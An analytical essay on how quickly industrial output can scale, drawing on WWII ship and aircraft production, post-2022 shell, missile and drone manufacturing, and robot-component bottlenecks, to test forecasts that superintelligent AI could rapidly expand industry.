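Output per hour rose by 122 per cent over three years, a compound rate of about 30 per cent a year. Thompson gives the usual estimate of 40 per cent a year, which is the total rise divided by three.

Construction time fell even faster, from over six months for each yard's first ships to 30 days by late 1943. Workers welded large sections elsewhere in the yard, and cranes lifted them onto the hull at the berth where the ship would be launched. Yards typically started another ship in the same berth within 24 hours of a launch, so shorter construction times let them build more ships in the berths they already had.

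On a learning curve, rapid improvement requires rapid growth in production. A yard that has built 150 ships needs to build another 150 to save the next 10 per cent. This happens quickly if production doubles every few months, but once production levels off, each further saving takes twice as long as the one before.

Simple estimates also overstate how much experience contributed to the productivity gains in Liberty shipbuilding. Yards installed more equipment as they built more ships, so comparing labor hours per ship with the number of ships built attributes some of the equipment's effect to practice. When Thompson (2001) accounted for investment, the estimated rate of learning changed substantially. Thompson also found that yards achieved part of the productivity gain by sacrificing quality. Many welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

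### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki also found that the government gave more orders to aircraft plants it expected to deliver, so the most experienced plants were often the ones that had been most productive from the start. A learning curve based on a simple comparison of plants would wrongly attribute that initial advantage to experience.

To separate the two, Ilzetzki used monthly records from 61 plants making 83 models of aircraft. Each plant reported the hours of work that had gone into the last plane it delivered that month and, every quarter, the floor space in use. Ilzetzki then estimated demand for each plant's planes from the number of planes of the same broad type, such as bombers or transports, that all the other plants were making. Those totals depended largely on military strategy, not on how well any one plant was run. Orders for transports, for example, surged when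 American forces began crossing the Pacific island by island.

Plants that received 1 per cent more demand raised their output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling demand would raise output per hour by about 26 per cent, and a plant would still need nearly 60 per cent more labour and floor space to double its output.

Productivity growth was 60 to 100 per cent higher at plants whose workers or machines were already near capacity when the war started. These plants moved about a tenth of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand. They also seem to have been more likely to replace near-handmade production with assembly lines, though the evidence is only suggestive. Managers tried to improve working conditions so that fewer people missed work or quit.

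Longer hours do not explain these gains. In the typical plant, the average working week fell from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45, and machines ran for fewer hours after 1942. Across the industry, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942, while the number of planes produced grew 3.5-fold. TFP therefore rose by 35 to 40 per cent. TFP rose by roughly 250 per cent if output is measured by weight, because planes became much heavier.

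Manufacturing as a whole did much worse. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economist Alexander Field calculates that manufacturing TFP fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth in total. He thinks the emphasis on learning has hidden the harm done by the sudden upheaval. The two findings are compatible, because a plant could improve quickly once it was making bombers while the country lost productivity by moving so many people and machines to unfamiliar work.

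The lasting benefits are also doubtful. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that the skill of mass-producing ships and bombers had little use after the war, because nobody wanted that mix of products again. Ilzetzki found one exception. Among aircraft plants that had run near capacity, those that produced more during the war patented more in the following decade.

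### How AI forecasters use the precedent

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, takes the wartime economy as its model. In it, superintelligent AIs convert existing factories to make robots, instructing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses in zones where the government has waived most regulations. *AI 2027* estimates in a footnote that this goes about five times faster than the wartime conversion did, and describes the figure as a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

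Kokotajlo explained the guess in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argued that the best industrialists are much faster than good ones, which suggests that people are nowhere near the limit. If Elon Musk builds things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he reasoned, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether regulation and other obstacles would cause delays, Kokotajlo replied that wartime factories had faced such obstacles too, so the historical record already includes those delays.

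Alexander used a smaller multiple in a joint interview with Kokotajlo, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander called the wartime conversion "kind of a comedy of errors" and estimated that superintelligence could do it three times as fast, in about a year. In Astral Codex Ten, though, Alexander expresses scepticism about that estimate. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that superintelligence could make an industrial expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

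These multiples depend on the three years at Willow Run. That time included building a new factory as well as struggling to reach full output, so it is a poor estimate of how long it takes to convert an old one. Linden took seven months to produce its first plane, and ordinary managers now refit American car plants in six to ten months. One year is therefore plausible for a single conversion, but much less so for thousands of suppliers that would all need machines and materials at the same time.

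### What better planning could have changed

Good planners could have avoided much of the trouble at Willow Run by building housing earlier and limiting design changes. The air force eventually agreed to buy standard planes and modify them at separate centres, which let assembly lines run without interruption. An AI that coached each worker through every step might also have helped plants train the millions of people who had never worked in a factory.

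Building and equipping factories would still have taken time. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft plants typically led to more usable floor space about nine months later. New factories also needed machine tools, and toolmakers had to increase output about sixfold between 1939 and 1942 to supply them.

At Willow Run, Ford took about 20 months to go from the government's request to its first complete bomber, and about 16 more to reach full output. If perfect planning had eliminated the second period but left the first unchanged, the plant would have reached full output about 1.8 times as fast. To be three or five times as fast, Ford would also have had to build and equip the plant much faster. Kokotajlo is right that the historical record already includes the bottlenecks, but dividing the whole period by five assumes that superintelligence would shorten every step about equally.

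### How well the comparison holds

America had a lot of idle workers and factories in 1940, but they explain the start of the wartime production boom much better than its peak. About 8 million people were unemployed in 1940. By 1944, about 17 million more people were working or in the armed forces, and formerly unemployed people could account for at most half of them. Ilzetzki cites research finding that the economy had no spare capacity left by 1941, and most of the growth in aircraft and ship production came after that.

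Differences between the products are harder to assess. Liberty ships used an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the scarce modern turbines, and a robot maker may have no equally simple substitute for a scarce part. But the bombers Ford built were far more complicated than its cars. Patel suggested that humanoid robots are more sophisticated than wartime bombers, and Alexander answered that modern car factories are also more sophisticated than wartime bomber factories. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo added that cars and robots share many components, including batteries, electric motors and sensors. Shared components make the conversion plausible, but they don't show that suppliers could produce enough of each part.

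The role of the state is a bigger difference. The US government banned civilian car production, controlled wages and decided who got steel and aluminium. It also paid for most of the new war plants and reimbursed aircraft makers' costs, with a fixed fee on top. Companies could therefore expand without fearing the end of the boom, a fear that has held back today's turbine and memory-chip makers. A government could offer similar guarantees in peacetime, but it would struggle to get voters to accept a ban on new cars unless they felt seriously threatened.

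The wartime precedent may understate how fast AI could expand industry in one respect. Robots could help build more robots, whereas the bombers and tanks made during the war did not add to factory capacity. Wartime growth also slowed partly because the government ran out of people to move into war production, and an industry that built robots to do its work could avoid that limit.

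## Shells, missiles and drones since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments wanted far more weapons, but they did not take over civilian industry the way the American government had in the 1940s. The United States spent billions of dollars on artillery shells, and by March 2026 it was making about two and a half times as many as before the invasion. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy and its factories under missile attack, went from making hardly any small attack drones to making millions a year.

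Ukraine's greater urgency can't be the whole explanation. Ukraine needed shells and air-defence missiles just as badly as drones, but it still relied on its allies for most of its shells and missiles.

### Artillery shells

A standard NATO howitzer fires a shell 155 millimetres across. One factory presses hot steel into a hollow body and machines it to shape. A second factory fills the body with explosive and packs the shell for shipping. Gunners load a separate charge of propellant behind the shell to drive it out of the barrel. The parts are almost perfect complements, since extra explosive is useless without a steel body to hold it.

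In 2022 the US Army planned to reach 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, an investment the Polish magazine Altair puts at $4.5 billion. Output doubled in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and reached 40,000 a month in summer 2024. It was still at that level in July 2025, nearly a year later, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). A month earlier, in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025), the Army's armaments chief had expected to miss the target by only a few months.

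| Date | Shells a month | Army's plan or forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,000 | 100,000 by October 2025 |
| Early 2024 | 28,000 | 70,000–80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 shell bodies by December 2028 |

Over the whole period, output grew by about 26 per cent a year, which doubles it every three years. The last figure, 36,000 shells a month, comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). In February 2026 an Army official put capacity at 56,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but that number probably describes what the plants could make if everything worked. At 36,000 a month, the United States would need about seven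 years to replace the three million shells it gave Ukraine.

The inspectors concluded that steel bodies were "the limiting factor", Army Times (2026) reports. Four plants were supposed to make about 100,000 of them a month in total. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives their output in March 2026. The plant at Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, met its target of 21,000. Scranton, also in Pennsylvania, made 15,000 of its 35,000, and a Canadian plant made about 10,000 of its 15,000. A new plant at Mesquite, Texas, made none of its 30,000.

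Those figures add up to 46,000 bodies, 10,000 more than the finished shells. Some of the difference may be bodies that were in transit or failed inspection. But the filling plants were also behind schedule, so a working plant at Mesquite would not on its own have raised output to 100,000.

Filling shells with explosive should soon stop limiting production. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, a plant in Kansas will be able to fill 12,000 shells a month and one at Camden, Arkansas, 50,000. With a modernised plant in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027. But it will then have at most about 91,000 shell bodies a month to fill, even if the older plants meet their targets and Mesquite meets its new, lower one.

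### What went wrong at Mesquite

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. To save time, its operator, General Dynamics, bought equipment designed for an older shell and adapted it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes officials who called the plan "a high-risk, high-reward opportunity". They knew the process was unproven but expected it to be quicker than ordering new machines.

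The company was missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and the Army ordered work to stop in August 2025. White writes in Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the order remained in force until at least April 2026. General Dynamics is now replacing the equipment, reportedly with $200 million of its own money.

More intelligence might have helped a good deal here, because accurate simulations of how hot steel moves through the adapted presses could have exposed the problem before anyone bought the presses. But officials already knew the plan was risky and could have ordered proven machines as a backup, which required only money and caution. Scranton, by contrast, fell short because it had trouble upgrading old equipment in buildings more than a century old.

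### European shells and the explosives shortage

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year and delivered about half of them on time. It then aimed for capacity to make 2 million a year by the end of 2025, or about 167,000 a month, though actual output can fall well below capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that combined American and European shell output was flat before the war and then grew about 1.7-fold a year. American output grew about 1.5-fold a year up to summer 2024, so Europe's probably grew faster.

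Rheinmetall's shell factory at Unterlüß, Germany, is a useful comparison with Mesquite. Rheinmetall opened it in August 2025, about 18 months after breaking ground, and planned to reach 350,000 shells a year by 2027. The company had made shells nearby for decades and used methods it already understood.

Europe's worst shortages were in explosives and propellant, which received about three-quarters of the EU's €500 million ammunition fund. Europe had one large TNT maker, in Poland, and the United States had made no TNT since 1986. A plant in Kentucky should restart American production in about 2028. The US Army can fill shells with another explosive made in Tennessee, so TNT isn't a hard limit. Propellant is harder to replace. Its main ingredient, nitrocellulose, usually comes from cotton fibres, most of which Europe has bought from China.

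### Missiles

Output of the PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced missile for America's Patriot air-defence system, grew much faster than output of the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, even though the Javelin is simpler. The PAC-3 MSE costs about $4 million and destroys an incoming missile by flying straight into it, which requires a precise radar seeker and a powerful rocket motor. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compared these two missiles with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, and GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket.

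| Missile | American orders before the invasion | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | None for 18 years | Stalled |
| Javelin | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | Over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | Over 1,000 in 2015–21 | Up over 100% |

The Pentagon moved quickly on all four. It placed an order for Stingers within 20 days of getting the money in May 2022, but expected the missiles no earlier than mid-2026. Some parts of the Stinger's seeker were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them. The missile is also assembled by hand, and most of the people who knew how to build it had retired.

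Production of the PAC-3 MSE missile rose because of decisions made before the war. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, began expanding the factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. The programme's managers also kept a plan for replacing parts before suppliers stopped making them. Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, and the investment that came with them, explain why production surged for some missiles and not others.

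Loidolt's sample is small, at four missiles, and was not chosen at random. The Army may also have been buying more of the PAC-3 MSE because it was new and worked well, which could have made its production easier to expand in any case. But the Stinger's missing parts and retired workers are direct evidence that a production line deteriorates when it gets no orders.

### Why missile output is hard to raise

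A study from the 2010s found that 98 per cent of the important parts it examined from the lower levels of the supply chain for 35 munitions had only one supplier. Rocket motors caused trouble for all four missiles Loidolt studied. Their makers have few civilian customers to keep their factories busy between wars. By one estimate, about 1,000 smaller suppliers provide materials and components for the motors. Missile makers also need special test equipment, which takes a long time to build and is expensive to keep ready when production stops.

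The 2026 war with Iran made the shortage worse. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated that the United States had used about two-thirds of its pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors, according to *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon wants nearly 14,000 interceptors for Patriot and THAAD, a system that hits missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does.

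Lockheed made about 620 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025 and plans to reach 2,000 a year. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) gives 2030 as the target date. Meeting it would require growth of about 26 per cent a year, the same rate at which American shell production has grown since 2022. THAAD production should rise from about 96 a year to 400. At the planned rates, the two lines together would need about six years to make 14,000 missiles, compared with about 20 years at the 2025 rates.

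Much of the new money goes to suppliers. The Pentagon is paying for a second source of Patriot rocket motors. L3Harris, which makes the current motors, won a $4.7 billion deal in September (Giangreco, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, 2026). Boeing received a larger deal for seekers (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*, 2026). Lockheed is also considering producing PAC-3 interceptors in Germany (Sprenger, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, 2026).

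AI could help well before a crisis. The Pentagon often doesn't know who its suppliers' suppliers are. AI agents could read millions of purchase records, work out which missiles depend on the same small company, and warn managers when a chip is about to go out of production. Every missile would then get the kind of planning that helped the PAC-3 MSE, though someone would still have to pay for the replacement parts.

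Qualification, the tests a new part or supplier has to pass, is harder to speed up. AI might redesign an obsolete circuit in a day, and better simulations could reduce the number of tests. But rocket propellant can crack as it ages, and a motor that fails on launch could kill the crew, so engineers will still want to fire real motors and store some for long periods to see how they age.

New weapons can also have serious production problems even when there is enough money. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the contractor has delivered only 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

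### Small drones

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show its camera feed and flies it into a target. Early in the war, Ukrainian volunteers built these drones at kitchen tables and in small workshops from parts made for hobby racing: a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors, a circuit board to keep it stable, a camera, a radio and a battery. They often strapped on a rocket-propelled grenade warhead. A new producer needed soldering irons and a few trained people, and could start within weeks. Builders tolerated failures that no missile maker would accept, because a dud cost only a few hundred dollars.

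Ukraine made a little over 2 million drones in 2024. For 2026, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimates 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone, so output has about doubled every year. In July, President Zelensky put production of all drones at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). These are wartime claims by people with reasons to exaggerate, but even half the claimed number would be remarkable.

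Government orders grew even faster. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, and orders were 5.5 times as high. Despite the headline, these figures measure purchases rather than production, and some of the increase may come from the agency buying drones that volunteers and army units used to buy for themselves.

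Denain and Rivière's figures seem to contradict this. They estimate that world production of FPV drones grew only 1.32-fold per year after the invasion, more slowly than American and European shell production. Their total for drones of all types is about 16 million in 2025, and hobbyists and photographers were already buying millions before the war. If the growth figure includes many civilian drones, it would hide most of the surge in Ukraine.

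Russia also makes small drones in huge numbers. President Putin said Russia made over 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Russia has invested heavily in larger drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has ordered over 100,000 drones this year (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). In January Ukraine's top general, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia was planning to make 1,000 a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). That would be 365,000 a year, so either Russia is far from reaching that rate or its plan counts more types of drone. Zelensky says Russia will spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

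### What the drones still need from China

China makes most of the world's civilian drones and their parts, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies both depend on it. According to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, Ukraine's military drones relied almost entirely on Chinese components in 2022. China has since tightened its export controls, which delays deliveries and raises prices.

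Ukrainian companies have replaced many of the Chinese components in their drones. The founder of one company, Vyriy, says in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) that it used to buy nearly 90 per cent of its attack drones' components from China and now gets 70 to 80 per cent from Ukraine. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026. The 28 per cent figure is misleading, since many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China.

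The remaining gaps are in basic components. Ukraine can assemble batteries but not make the cells inside them, and it can wind motors but has to import the magnets. Thermal cameras need foreign sensors, as well as lenses containing germanium, a metal abundant in China. The manufacturer TAF Industries estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by 60 per cent and cut production by about the same percentage. With a fixed budget, a 60 per cent rise in costs would reduce purchases by only 38 per cent. The larger estimated fall in production therefore implies that Western suppliers couldn't make enough parts at any reasonable price.

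Making parts in Ukraine also speeds up redesign. Ukrainian manufacturers can change a drone made from local parts in days, while changes that depend on foreign suppliers can take months. This speed matters a great deal when Russian forces find a new way to jam the radio link.

### Needing fewer rounds

AI has already made some drones more effective. In the last few hundred metres of an attack, jamming or hills often cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Some Ukrainian drones now carry a small computer that recognises the target on camera and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

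If the hit rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent, the same number of drones hits five times as many targets. At the growth rates since 2022, drone factories would need over two years to increase their output fivefold, and American shell factories would need seven years. The improvement in accuracy is a one-time gain, because a hit rate can't go above 100 per cent. The enemy will also look for a defence. Satellite-guided Excalibur shells were very accurate when they first reached Ukraine, but Russian jamming soon made most of them miss.

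Cheap guidance can also relieve the missile shortage. Ukraine now shoots down Russian long-range drones with small interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each, so 2,000 of them cost about as much as one Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile. The interceptor drones are far too slow to catch a ballistic missile, but each drone they shoot down can save a Patriot missile for a target that only a Patriot can stop.

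### AI and software in arms factories

The Mesquite plant was one of the most modern arms factories in America, and the Army advertised that it was highly automated and could record production data digitally. The plant at Camden also has automation and digital quality tracking, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. Digital records can help engineers find out why a line makes faulty parts, but they did not make the adapted presses at Mesquite work.

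The US Navy has reported a clearer success with AI. In December 2025 it announced that software from the data company Palantir had cut planning time for submarine work at one shipyard from 160 hours to under 10 minutes. Submarine builders were then completing little more than one attack submarine a year, against a goal of two. Faster planning should help if it stops workers from waiting for parts, but the shipyards were also short of trained welders and behind schedule on large components.

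Some newer companies are building whole factories around software. Hadrian, which makes precision metal parts for rockets and weapons, uses software to plan how its machines cut each part, and says it can train new workers in about a month. This would have helped the Stinger programme, whose skilled workers had retired. Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, announced in 2025 that it would build Arsenal-1, a plant of 5 million square feet in Ohio, to make tens of thousands of weapons a year. Anduril designs its products to use commercial parts and ordinary manufacturing methods where it can, which may matter more than its factory software.

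Planned capacity is weak evidence of either company's output. The Army planned for 30,000 shell bodies a month at Mesquite, but almost two years after the plant's opening ceremony, inspectors found that it had made none. Monthly deliveries that a customer has tested and accepted would be much better evidence.

### Contracts and procurement rules

Congress normally funds American weapons one year at a time, and the armed forces often cut munitions orders first when budgets are tight. Suppliers therefore fear a slump, as turbine and memory-chip makers do, and they may have only one customer. Congress has allowed more multi-year munitions contracts since 2022. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements for Patriot and THAAD go further by promising steady demand over several years and dealing directly with suppliers, instead of leaving that to Lockheed. The agreements still depend on Congress for funding.

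Faster contracting has its own risks. The Army awarded the Mesquite work without competition by adding it to the company's existing contract at Scranton. Officials at Scranton, who had complaints about the company's punctuality and maintenance, told inspectors they were concerned that no other company could bid. The contracting office replied that nobody had raised such concerns at the time and that it had followed the rules. The Army used a similar shortcut in 2025 for a $635 million artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). Competition might have delayed Mesquite by some months, but a rival bidder would have had good reason to point out that the equipment was unproven.

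Ukraine changed its rules more thoroughly. In 2023 it removed taxes on imported drone parts, simplified the approval of new models and let manufacturers earn profits of up to 25 per cent. Army units can now order drones from an online marketplace with points they earn for confirmed hits. Manufacturers find out within weeks which designs work, while an American missile maker may wait years between wars for comparable evidence.

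Foreign funding brought back some of the restrictions. In October, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused. EU procurement rules would have barred Ukraine from spending EU money on Chinese drone parts, so Ukraine obtained an exemption, according to Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* and CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

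### Redesign as a way round a shortage

Production of established shell and missile designs grew slowly for four years, despite plenty of money and the urgency of a war, while output of drones, a new weapon made of ordinary parts, doubled every year. If AI mainly helped companies make more of their existing products, arms production would probably grow at about the pace of American shells. It could grow several times faster if AI could redesign those products around parts that other industries already make by the million.

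Drone production grew quickly because it needed only a small share of the electronics industry's output. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, according to Denain and Rivière, so 10 million drones use roughly one in 700. Missile makers have no comparable civilian industry to supply rocket motors. An AI trying to increase missile production might achieve more by searching for a design that needs less of the scarce component than by managing suppliers better.

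It is less clear how much this would depend on greater intelligence. Hobbyists and soldiers worked out the FPV drone without any help from AI, and the parts had been on sale for years. Before 2022, the main things missing were an army that wanted millions of these drones and a government willing to buy from amateurs. AI would help more where the redesign itself is difficult, but physics also constrains those designs more. A shell has to survive enormous acceleration in the barrel, and a missile that intercepts a ballistic warhead has to be very fast, whatever its parts cost.

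Drone production still faces some of the older arms industry's shortages, including that of explosives. If 8.5 million drones a year each carry half a kilogram of explosive, they need about 4,250 tonnes a year. American shell plants use about 4,700 tonnes a year at their March 2026 production rate.

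## Robots that make robots

Ukraine could multiply its drone output because the electronics industry already made the parts by the million. A humanoid robot can use the same cheap cameras and batteries, but its joints need precise gears that manufacturers make in much smaller numbers. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

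The analysis first combined the current growth in output of each kind of robot with the effect of past surges in demand, such as those for wartime tanks and Ukrainian drones. It then examined which factories and components would run short first.

### How many robots the world makes

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–25 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
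| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Robot arms, which do most of the factory work done by robots, have the slowest growth. The industry's trade federation, IFR (2026), puts 2025 installations of industrial robots at over 600,000, up 11 per cent from 2024. At that rate, annual output would double in under seven years.

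Humanoid output has so far stayed close to its trend of doubling every six months, which would quadruple output from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. The market researcher Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter follows the trend, the year's total will be about 61,000.

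Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely, however. Counterpoint found about 22,000 worldwide in the first half of the year, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report's count of over 40,000 from China alone. Chinese companies dominate on any count, with a share above 97% according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

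If the trend in humanoid production continued until 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière don't expect this, because output is easy to double from a few hundred robots and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because companies buy those to inspect and guard sites.

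### The gears in a robot's joints

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, while a robot's shoulder has to move slowly and lift a heavy arm. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the turning force. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor turning 50 times a second turns the joint once a second, with nearly 50 times the motor's turning force.

In one common type, the strain wave or harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible gear, pressing the gear's teeth against a rigid ring. If the flexible gear has 100 teeth and the ring has 102, each turn of the plug shifts the gear by only two teeth, or a fiftieth of a turn. The teeth have to fit very closely because a tenth of a degree of slack in the shoulder moves a hand 60 centimetres away by a millimetre.

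Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number a fairly simple humanoid needs. For example, the world makes about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The table gives the lowest of these limits.

| Component | Humanoids a year, if robot makers took the whole supply |
|---|---|
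| Planetary reducers, for joints that bear weight | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, which measure twisting force | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push | 1,500,000 |

The real ceilings are lower for now because makers of industrial robots and machine tools also buy these parts. Better robot hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's Optimus has dozens of small motors in its hands, and if other companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

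But 500,000 is about 30 times the 2025 output, and reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. Their 2028 forecast is consistent with estimates in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) that China's harmonic reducer market will grow from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, a rate that would double it by 2028. Unit sales may be growing faster than revenue if prices are falling.

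Suppliers are also changing how they make joints. Chen Xiangbin, who runs the parts maker Schaeffler in China, said at an August conference that most companies still machine a key type of reducer, which is slow, and that Schaeffler now stamps it. Chen also complained that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble, according to Zhang (2026), in *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 complete joints in 2025 and expects to sell over a million in 2026, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*. The 2026 figure is the company's own forecast, given at a trade show, but even a third of it would more than triple EYOU's 2025 sales.

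### What a surge in demand could achieve by 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become very useful at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Past surges in demand raised such yearly multipliers by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which here gives 3.5 to 5.5. After three years of growth at that rate, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year.

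Their final forecast is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and at most 120,000 workers, so labour would be a small problem.

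Forecasts that don't assume a surge are far lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia thinks yearly shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s.

If 10 million robots each did the work of three people by running day and night, they would equal 30 million workers, less than 1 per cent of the world's workforce. That is too few to transform the world economy at once, but they would matter much more if one country had most of them.

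The forecast assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build robots. Denain and Rivière expect robots to start helping after the first few waves of production. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects both assumptions. He told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. But converting one American car plant now takes at least six months, and the converted plants would all need reducers at the same time.

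### Can AI get ten times the output from people?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, uses its title term for rapid growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. It divides this growth into three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace them, and finally microscopic machines would take over production.

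In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI watches them and advises each one in real time. AI also improves whole factories and coordinates large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early. Forethought estimates that output would grow by a factor of about 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this gain within a few years.

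The figure for workers comes from studies in which the top workers at a firm, about one in 700, produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To achieve that gain, AI would have to make the average worker as productive as these top workers. It could teach their methods but not their strength or quick hands. Workers also have to wait for machines. If machines set the pace for half of a shift, doubling the workers' speed raises output by only a third.

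The factor of 3 for firms is less certain. Top firms are about three times as productive as average ones, but part of their lead comes from better equipment, which good planning can't supply quickly. Another part may come from better workers, which the first factor already includes. The studies behind the figure give a range of 1.7 to 3.7.

Doubling the number of manual workers by moving people out of office jobs would require at least one office worker to switch for every existing manual worker. There are too few office workers worldwide for that, because manual workers are the large majority. Rich countries have a larger share of office workers, but some of them would retire or live on savings rather than take a job in a foundry.

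Multiplying the factors also assumes that output rises in proportion to labour, even with the same machines. In the standard production formula, doubling both the number of workers and how much each one does raises output only 2.6-fold. Tripling total factor productivity (TFP) as well raises it about eightfold. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is 0.5 and TFP rises only 1.7-fold, output rises about 3.6-fold.

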